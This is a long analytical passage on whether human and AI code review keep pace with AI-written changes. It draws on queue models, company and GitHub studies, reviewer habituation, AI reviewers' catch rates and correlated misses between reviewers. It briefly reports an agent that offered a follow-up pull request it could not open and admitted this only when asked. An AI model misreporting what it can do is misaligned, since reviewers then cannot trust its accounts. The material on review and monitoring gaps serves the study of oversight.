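Supporters can fairly answer the moral objection by pointing out that users are also harmed by faults that reviewers miss, and that the harm is greater if everyone gets the new version at once. This answer is weaker when a company uses staged release as a reason to check less beforehand. Majors rejects that reasoning in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026), and says readers were wrong to think the argument was for abandoning code review.

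In Liguori's account, Amazon also requires a team member to approve every change before the automated release begins, and that reviewer is the last person to consider whether the change can be undone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose that people review designs and policies instead of each line of code, and that AI agents test code they didn't write. They report that one of their AI tools cut the average time to bring incidents under control by 10% and another cut it by about 44%. They don't report how often changes that no person had read caused incidents.

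## Whether AI-written changes are outrunning human review

Amazon's staged releases run unattended, but a colleague still has to approve each change first. That approval provides little oversight if changes arrive faster than the team can properly review them.

### A queue of changes

Suppose a team can complete *m* reviews a day, and *a* changes arrive each day. As long as *a* is smaller than *m*, the average time from submitting a change to finishing its review, in days, is

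1 / (*m* − *a*)

For a team that can complete 10 reviews a day:

- If 8 changes arrive a day, each takes 1 / (10 − 8) = half a day on average.
- If 9.5 arrive, each takes 1 / (10 − 9.5) = two days. Arrivals have risen by 19% and the delay has quadrupled.
- If 16 arrive, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by six changes a day. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 days for its turn.

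The formula treats the team as a single reviewer who handles one change at a time. It assumes that changes arrive at random times but at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that every change waits until somebody has reviewed it. Real teams break all of these assumptions. For instance, agents may submit work in bursts, which lengthens delays.

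AI can affect both the rate at which changes arrive and the rate at which people review them. If AI-written changes took 25% longer to review, the team could complete only eight reviews a day and would fall behind even if changes still arrived at the original rate of eight a day.

The most important assumption is that every change waits for a review. A team that receives 16 changes a day can get back to a half-day delay by letting half of them skip human review. Reviewers can also shorten the queue by approving changes after a glance, which raises *m*. A short queue therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are keeping up.

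Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain why a sensible reviewer might start skipping. In their model, an hour spent on one AI draft delays everything behind it. The reviewer therefore checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

θ / (κ × *K*)

Here θ is the loss from the delay that an hour of review causes, κ is the rate at which review removes errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts. In one of the paper's worked examples, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises the error probability above which the reviewer checks a draft from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then accepts without checking drafts that have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which they would have checked before. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows how overload can weaken review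 even when reviewers aren't lazy.

Bartolucci and Vivo also allow the time per task to vary in any way. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is then

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *s*

where *s* is the average human time per task, ρ is the share of the team's time that tasks fill, and *c*² is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its average. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks come back for long repairs, so the average is 51 minutes and varies much more. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If nine arrive every ten hours, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI.

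AI can shorten the queue of a nearly overloaded team if the number of tasks stays the same. If AI also increased the number of tasks by a third, the team would be overloaded.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and the 196,212 pull requests they submitted between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

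Comparing the whole company before and after the announcement would mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI tools, and used colleagues who hadn't started as a reference. The answer depends on how the calculation treats trends that affected everybody:

| Method | Rise in a developer's pull requests after adopting AI |
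|---|---|
| One company-wide shift, at the date of the announcement | 42% |
| A separate allowance for each calendar month | 22% |
| Comparison only with developers yet to adopt (Callaway and Sant'Anna's method) | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Prediction from months without AI (Borusyak and colleagues' method) | 14%, weakly significant |

These figures treat adoption as a single step, but output also rose as developers used AI more. In He and colleagues' preferred estimate, a developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and about 46% in total at April 2026 levels of use. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. AI may have caused some of it, for example through better models, but the data aren't enough to determine how much. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output per developer by between 1.5 and 2.09.

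Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. *Substantive reviews*, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39% of requests to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

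| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more requests than before, and the increase roughly matched the growth in the number of reviewers. But about seven in eight of the additional requests got either an approval without comments or no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

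The delays fit the queue model too. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged requests were finished. For all requests, that time peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For requests with a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company had restored its overall speed by giving fewer requests a substantive review. Late in the study, it also began approving some requests automatically.

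When He and colleagues compared requests to merge code of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of correction. However, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of correction.

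Changes outran careful human review at this company. A reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without comment, or leave only a trivial comment, but neither easily explains such a large shift. The company was unusual, though. It had unlimited budgets for AI tools, many new codebases and a public target, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. They don't report whether the requests that still got a substantive review were the riskiest. If they were, the company was doing roughly what supporters of risk-based review recommend.

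### What the reversal rate leaves open

Reversal rates suggest that thinner review did not let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and individual developers' shares did not rise when they adopted AI. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues take the steady share of reversals as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't show that quality held up. With three times as many requests, the same share means users face roughly three times as many reversals. Engineers reverse a change only when somebody has noticed a fault, and they often repair the fault without reversing the change. The count also misses production incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

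The growth in bug fixes at the same company is less comforting. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. Some of these fixes may have cleared up old faults that nobody had had time to fix, and others may have repaired new AI-written code. He and colleagues had no bug-tracking records to tell the two apart.

### Much more code, a few more releases

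If people limit how fast software gets finished, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two 21 to 30 weeks later.

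They did this for three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which carry out a task alone. A *commit* is a saved set of edits, and a *release* is a packaged version of the software for users.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
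|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The last column adds up the other three. Summaries of the paper seem to disagree because they use different columns. MIT Sloan and Quartz (2026) both accurately report the paper's results, but MIT Sloan gives the combined figures, a 180% increase in coding activity and 30% more releases, while Quartz gives those for interactive agents alone, 741% more code and 20% more releases.

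Demirer and colleagues estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a stage of the work combines code *X* and human effort *H*, and that both count equally. With this elasticity, its output is

(½ × *X*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, output is also 1. Because human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

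Some of the growth in activity may have occurred because developers happened to try a new tool during a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after adoption. That is far less than the 109% rise for interactive agents, but about the same as the rise in releases. AI-written code can also be wordy, which inflates the line counts.

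The gap between code and releases is consistent with reviewers being a bottleneck but doesn't prove it. An article from the publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures were already slowing software delivery. It cites data on 28 million test runs from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for other companies. Activity was high on separate copies of the code, where developers try things out, while the flow of work into the main version was flat or falling. Slow reviewers could explain this, as could a lot of experiments that nobody intended to finish.

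### Reviewers' own accounts

In July and August 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those asked to compare now with before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it was harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% said it was easier.

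About a third of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. 47% said this happened more often than before AI, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Oversized requests had become more common for 60% of respondents and less common for 13%.

Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of those asked thought it made their reviews better and faster. But people who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that overload leads people to adopt AI review, not the reverse. Another possibility is that reviewers use any time they save to read the next request.

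Only 9% of the people invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more willing to answer. Respondents didn't report a clear increase in requests merging before they could review them, so the strain at this company seems to have made reviews shallower more than it made people miss them. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that some ways of involving AI agents in reviews go with shorter delays. This is more hopeful, but He and colleagues also saw shorter delays when requests skipped substantive review.

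### Public projects that began reviewing more

Agarwal and colleagues, in their work on opinions about code review, found that human review of agents' changes became more common. They examined 2,860 public GitHub projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. Early in the period, which began in May 2025, more than half of the agents' merged requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for requests written by people, which stayed at about 14%. The median time to merge an agent's request rose from about 20 minutes to two to three hours.

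Maintainers apparently stopped assuming they could accept agents' work without scrutiny. They also seem to have chosen which changes to review, since they left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

These figures cover only merged requests. A project like DataFusion, with 500 requests waiting, could have reviewed every change it merged and still be receiving requests faster than it can review them. Much of the difference between the two sets of results may be because public projects can leave a stranger's work in the queue, while the company in He and colleagues' study had told its own staff to produce more.

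The results also depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues recorded who took part in reviewing each merged request and averaged the shares across projects. These averages cover the whole period, including the early months when agents' work often went unreviewed.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
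| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How often agents' pull requests get independent review depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is considered the author, that person counts, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests were independently reviewed, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is considered a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot follows the second definition, which is better for catching misunderstandings. For example, someone who asked the agent for "one reduction per order" is unlikely to notice during review that the shop allows two.

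Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such records show what is changing but not why, so they turned to what developers write about code review. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to select those that discussed review in substance. From these, they drew a random sample of 3,100 across different kinds of source and used a language model to help label the claims in each. They tried to extract causes and effects automatically, but the resulting 15,029 statements were mostly shallow and repetitive, so they built their theory by hand from the labelled claims.

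The resulting diagram has 26 factors and 67 links between them. One link runs from a heavier review load to shallower reviews. Three links are contested, including the effect of automated review on code quality. The theory's main claim is that whether review improves or deteriorates depends on the reviewers' expertise and the team's rules, and isn't determined by AI.

The theory is based on what developers believe, and some of the sources were companies that sell AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues did not test any of the links in it. But the link between load and shallow reviews is consistent with Bartolucci and Vivo's model and with the growth in silent approvals that He and colleagues measured.

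### The queue of security fixes

AI is also lengthening the queue of security fixes that every organisation running the affected software has to test and install. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 570 for July, 400 for August and 974 for September. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives more than 1,400 for October and 1,093 for November, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws.

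Totals vary with the counting method. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the higher count for November, 1,235 flaws. For the year to that point, Krebs on Security counts more than 5,100 fixes, while KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 flaws. All of these counts show a very large increase.

If an operator spends ten minutes deciding whether each fix matters to the organisation's systems, a hundred fixes take about 17 hours and 1,093 take about 182, which is more than a month's work for one person. In practice, operators install many fixes together as one update, which saves time. But if the update breaks something, they may have to do without every fix in it until they find the cause.

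Delaying an update is also risky, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The Stack (2026) attributes the surge to powerful cybersecurity models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and notes that such models can sometimes exploit flaws quickly as well as find them. An operator who used to spend two weeks testing an update may no longer have that long.

So far, the number of exploited flaws hasn't risen with the number of fixes. KBY Technologies counted 21 Microsoft flaws marked as exploited in 2026, compared with 23 the year before, although the total number of flaws was 4.7 times as high. This favours installing fixes for the most dangerous flaws first, but nobody knows in advance which of the more than 5,000 flaws attackers will use.

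### Data that would settle the question

Code-hosting platforms record when a request arrived and who approved it, but not whether anyone read it. To find out whether reviewers are keeping up, researchers would need to know, for every request a team receives:

- who or what wrote it, and how risky it was
- when somebody other than the author or the person who ran the agent started reading it, and how long they spent
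- whether it merged, was rejected or is still waiting
- which later faults and incidents came from it.

Reviewers are keeping up if both the delay and the share of requests that get a careful independent reading hold steady as volume rises. They aren't keeping up if the delay holds steady only because that share is falling. Researchers would need these records from many kinds of organisation, because the best evidence so far comes from one ambitious company and a sample of public projects. They would also need to start before every developer in a company uses AI, since He and colleagues had few non-users left to compare with by early 2026.

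Finding out whether the lost reviews matter would take an experiment. A company could randomly choose which low-risk changes a person reviews and which only an AI reviews, then count the incidents each group causes. Meta recorded roughly one serious incident for every 600 changes in 2023. At that rate, the trial would need about 14,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The part of Meta that the figure comes from could gather enough changes in weeks, but a team that merges 200 changes a week would need more than two and a half years.

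## What human and AI reviewers catch and what gets past them

Skipping a review does harm only if the change was faulty and the reviewer would have noticed. Agents still fail at many harder tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents handle its researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

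A 25% success rate doesn't mean that three quarters of the changes reaching reviewers are wrong, because a researcher who steps in halfway may end up with correct code, and an agent that gets stuck may never submit anything. Wrong changes that look finished are a greater risk. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted such cases in a public benchmark where agents fix reported problems in open-source software. Of 14,446 fixes that passed the benchmark's own tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stricter set. Some of the stricter tests require more than the original request, so the true share of wrong fixes is probably lower.

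### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times in public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They sorted the resulting 11,429 reviews into tenths, according to how many agent-written requests the reviewer had already dealt with:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
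|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, the person only commented. The number of comments fell by 22%. The median time from opening a request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

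Yu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The requests didn't get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. In January they approved agents' requests less often than people's in the same projects (31% against 38%), but by June they approved agents' requests about ten percentage points more often.

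That leaves three explanations. The agents all received updates during 2025, so their work may have improved, and reviewers may have correctly learned to approve it more often. Reviewers may have been overloaded, which would explain the longer waits. Or they may have grown used to finding nothing wrong and started checking less carefully, which psychologists call habituation.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because earned trust would also reduce comments. A reviewer who finds less to object to will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read.

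The dataset doesn't record how good the code was, which researchers would need to know to choose between the explanations. Suppose each review concerned a different request. If 42% of requests deserved approval by the end, the reviewers may have made no mistakes. If only 28% still did, at least a third of the late approvals were wrong.

A company could test whether rising approvals reflect earned trust by slipping deliberately faulty changes into the review queue, blocking them from merging, and tracking how many its reviewers catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, it would need about 93 planted faults in each of the two periods compared. A steady catch rate alongside rising approvals would point to earned trust, while a falling one would point to habituation or overload. Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones could help distinguish habituation from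 overload.

In September 2026, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed up by looking for signs of habituation in the language of 10,104 comments from the same dataset. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often a comment referred to particular code, and whether it asked for something. None of these measures declined reliably with experience, and the average comment stayed about the same length. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but without noticeably less effort in each.

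Each reviewer's style drifted in its own direction, and reviewers' approval tended to change before how often their comments mentioned particular code did. Managers therefore can't expect an early warning from the wording of reviews. The follow-up's best classifier for telling a reviewer's later comments from earlier ones had an F1 score (a common accuracy measure) of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later". Yu and colleagues conclude that the cleanest test would be the rate of defects found after merging.

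Reviewers' stated opinions don't establish how carefully they review AI-written requests either. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in these requests. They may well have been sincere, but they could still have become less careful after dozens of uneventful reviews.

### Who reviews agents' work, and what they comment on

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI tools had commented on another 23%, and people had taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Duma and colleagues count an approval without comments as no review, so the 61% may include some pull requests that people read carefully.

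When the comparison is limited to the same projects, however, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with which projects use agents than with reviewers ignoring agents' requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed AI-written requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally. The exception was "fleet operators", contributors who use agents heavily, whose requests got a human review less than 30% of the time.

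People's role in those reviews differed much more. Among requests that received a review, people alone reviewed 8% of those from agents, compared with 25% of those written by humans. About 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. A dashboard that counts every human comment as oversight would include those instructions.

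In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review discussions attached to particular blocks of code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement. Human reviewers did that too, but 31% of their opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why a line had been removed, compared with 17% on agent-written code. People may ask agents less because they expect a poor answer. In one exchange, an agent offered to open a follow-up pull request and didn't admit that it couldn't until the reviewer asked where the request was.

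The best-known result from this research is that authors adopted 56.5% of the replacement code that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of what AI reviewers suggested. It sounds damning, but AI reviewers made many more suggestions:

| | Suggestions | Adopted | Approximate number adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, all kinds | 25,673 | 56.5% | 14,500 |
| AI reviewers, all kinds | 88,011 | 16.6% | 14,600 |
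| Human reviewers, defects only | 616 | 53.7% | 330 |
| AI reviewers, defects only | 33,019 | 16.7% | 5,500 |

AI reviewers thus contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, and far more about defects. The defect comparison overstates their advantage, because people often describe a defect without writing the fix, and Zhong and colleagues selected projects where AI reviewers were active. But an author who ignores five suggestions in six can still gain a lot from the sixth, though dismissing the others takes time.

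Zhong and colleagues also sampled 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24%, the author fixed the code in a different way, so the AI had probably found a real problem. In 11%, the author said the problem was fixed, but no matching change appeared. These shares may not hold for all rejected suggestions, since more than 85% of the discussions that AI reviewers started got no reply.

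Adopted AI suggestions increased code length and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. AI suggestions added about a quarter of a line each on average, compared with less than a tenth of a line for human suggestions.

### Tests with known faults

Adoption rates don't account for faults that no reviewer mentioned. To measure those, researchers have to give reviewers code with known faults, along with sound code to measure false alarms.

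Shen and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 90 fixes agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by the stricter standard and 35 were correct. Three current Claude models reviewed every fix at three effort settings. They could read the whole codebase and run their own tests, but could not use the internet or see the official solution.

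| Model | Wrong fixes accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct fixes rejected | Average cost per review, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | 4.4 / 9.5 / 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | 2.3 / 2.7 / 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong fixes. If a team received 1,000 fixes, of which 167 were wrong (the proportion in the Django data), Opus at medium effort would stop about 88 of the wrong ones and let 79 through. It would also reject about 48 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections would be mistakes. Correct fixes would make up 91% of those it accepted, compared with 83% of those the team received. That improvement is worth 9.5 cents a review, but the reviewer can't safely replace tests.

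The reviewers may be better than these numbers suggest. An AI model later checked the labels and judged that, of the 55 "wrong" fixes, the original request clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium effort accepted one of those six, but six cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and nobody else has checked the judgements. At least two of the researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review to decide which changes may be merged.

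In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong fix, the reviewing model described the defect that made the fix fail. The model may have treated the defect as outside the scope of the request, and sometimes that may have been correct. A team that acts only on the verdict loses this information. It could instead send a person any accepted change whose review includes a specific concern, though people would then have more to read.

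These were single reviews costing a few cents, so they don't show what Anthropic's $15-to-$25 review, with several agents and a checking step, would catch. They do show improvement over earlier tools. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer often missed serious, well-known security holes such as SQL injection and commented mostly on style and typos. That result is more than a year old.

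A stricter reviewer can catch nearly every defect if its users can tolerate the false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested checks on AI-written scientific code by planting 65 defects and adding 69 sound changes. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached an AI reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of these and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects but also rejected 40 sound changes. In their system, an agent reworks and resubmits each rejected change, so a false alarm only adds another automated round, but a team of busy engineers would find that many false alarms hard to tolerate.

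Whether a reviewer catches a fault depends on the type of fault as much as on the model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each of five functions. Claude always caught textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. When finding the bug required knowledge of a particular business or field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five reviews called the method correct and instead questioned whether the data was sorted.

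Researchers have run far fewer such tests on people. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people working without AI did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. AI models have improved greatly since then, while unaided people presumably haven't. But Shen and colleagues didn't give their 90 fixes to human reviewers, so it isn't clear that a person would have accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong ones, particularly if they were tired and had only ten minutes at the end of the day.

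### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one reviewer misses many faults, the obvious remedy is to add another. How much that helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the standard formula. If the reviewers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of all faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

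*m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ × (1 − *m*₂))

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, *r* is 0 and both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice as many. If *r* is 1, they miss the same faults, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 AI models judge factual claims and using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These were claims, not code, but the formula shows what such a difference would be worth to two reviewers who each miss 30%:

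| Correlation between misses | Where it comes from | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent reviewers | 9.0% |
| 0.26 | Models from different families | 14.5% |
| 0.36 | Models from the same family | 16.6% |
| 0.57 | Two Claude models on the Django fixes | 21.0% |
| 1 | A reviewer who repeats the first one's verdict | 30.0% |

Choosing a second model from another company would cut shared misses by about two percentage points. The gain was smaller in Gorbett and colleagues' own data, where both models accepted 8.9% of false claims instead of 9.8%, and it disappeared under a second way of reading the verdicts. Choosing a more accurate second reviewer often helps more than choosing one that differs more from the first. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, provide only about as much independent information as two.

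The 0.57 correlation comes from Shen and colleagues' counts. Of the 55 wrong fixes, Opus at medium effort missed 26, Haiku at high effort missed 28, and both missed the same 21. Independent reviewers with those miss rates would both have missed about 13. The correlation may be too high, because if some of the fixes labeled wrong were acceptable, both models were right to accept them. Adding Haiku to Opus would have caught five more wrong fixes, but it would also have raised the number of correct fixes rejected from two to between four and six.

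Asking the same model again helps least when its answers are stable. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, and no verdict changed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading rival found 56.7%. But two reviews by the rival did about as well as the mixed pair, so the rival may have been a better reviewer. A weak model from another company did no better than the model that wrote the material did when reviewing its own work.

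An author and a reviewer can also share blind spots, which is the circular validation Farrag warned about. Zhong and colleagues found 928 discussions in which an AI reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own. Shared training data could have a similar effect. Opus accepted 71% of wrong fixes when it seemed to be relying on memory of the official solution, and 46% otherwise. It may have accepted those fixes because they resembled the solution it remembered, though their faults may also have been harder to spot.

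People can create the same problem by reading the AI's review first. An engineer who sees "no issues found" and approves the change misses whatever the AI missed, so the change has two approvals on record but only the protection of one review. A team could ask reviewers to write down their own concerns before opening the AI's comments. This loses some of the time that AI review saves, so it makes the most sense for the riskiest changes.

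### What reaches production

Evidence is mixed on whether the faults reviewers miss show up after release. The 2024 report from DORA, Google's yearly survey of people who build software, estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. Stability depends on how often releases fail and how much unplanned repair follows. By 2025, respondents who used more AI reported faster delivery but still less stability. AI may not be the cause, because teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI and break things more often.

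Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering teams and has data from those teams' own systems. In 2025 it reported that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% longer reviewing each one, and had 9% more bugs per developer. The company has a commercial interest in findings that worry managers, and its customers may not be typical. The figures are also less alarming than they sound, because bugs per pull request fell by about 45% if the output and bug figures describe the same developers.

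By contrast, He and colleagues found that the share of changes later reversed stayed flat at a company that doubled its output per developer. A steady share of many more changes still means more failures in total, so this finding is consistent with the reports of instability.

The true failure rate can also rise while the reversal rate stays the same. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, engineers have less reason to restore the old version. If they used to reverse every faulty change and now reverse only half, a steady 2% reversal rate would mean that faulty changes had risen from 2% to 4%.

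A company could settle much of this with an experiment. It would randomly assign similar tasks to agents or people and put the results through the same review, with the author's identity hidden. It would then trace every reversal, repair and incident back to the original task and add up the cost. It should count failures per task, because an agent may split a job into more pull requests than a person would, which would make its failure rate per request look lower. It would also need to keep counting for at least several months, because a two-week count could miss faults that appear only at the end of the financial year.

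## Whether a bad change can be stopped before it spreads

A fault that every reviewer misses may do little harm if it stays on one machine. It does far more when other systems spread it, which they do in four main ways.

Shared components are the oldest way for a bad change to spread. Thousands of systems may use the same library or operating system, and each picks up a faulty change when it next updates. Services within one company also share components. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* describes a disruption of nearly three days, starting on 31 August 2026, which Microsoft traced to an authentication configuration used across its services.

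Configuration changes usually spread faster than code changes, because large services copy their settings to every region, sometimes within seconds. In 2022, a faulty update to the central store of settings for Microsoft's services caused failures in several regions and a five-hour worldwide outage, according to a news report that Bournemouth University reposted.

Failover, which moves work from broken machines to healthy ones, normally limits damage. But if heavy traffic broke the first machine, moving that traffic can break the next one, which then passes on an even larger load.

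Coding agents add a newer way for bad changes to spread. An agent reads existing code before it writes more, and agents working in teams often read one another's submissions, so one agent's shortcut can become the pattern that the others follow.

### Speed and time to detection

A rough measure of how far a fault gets is

systems reached = speed of spread × time to detection

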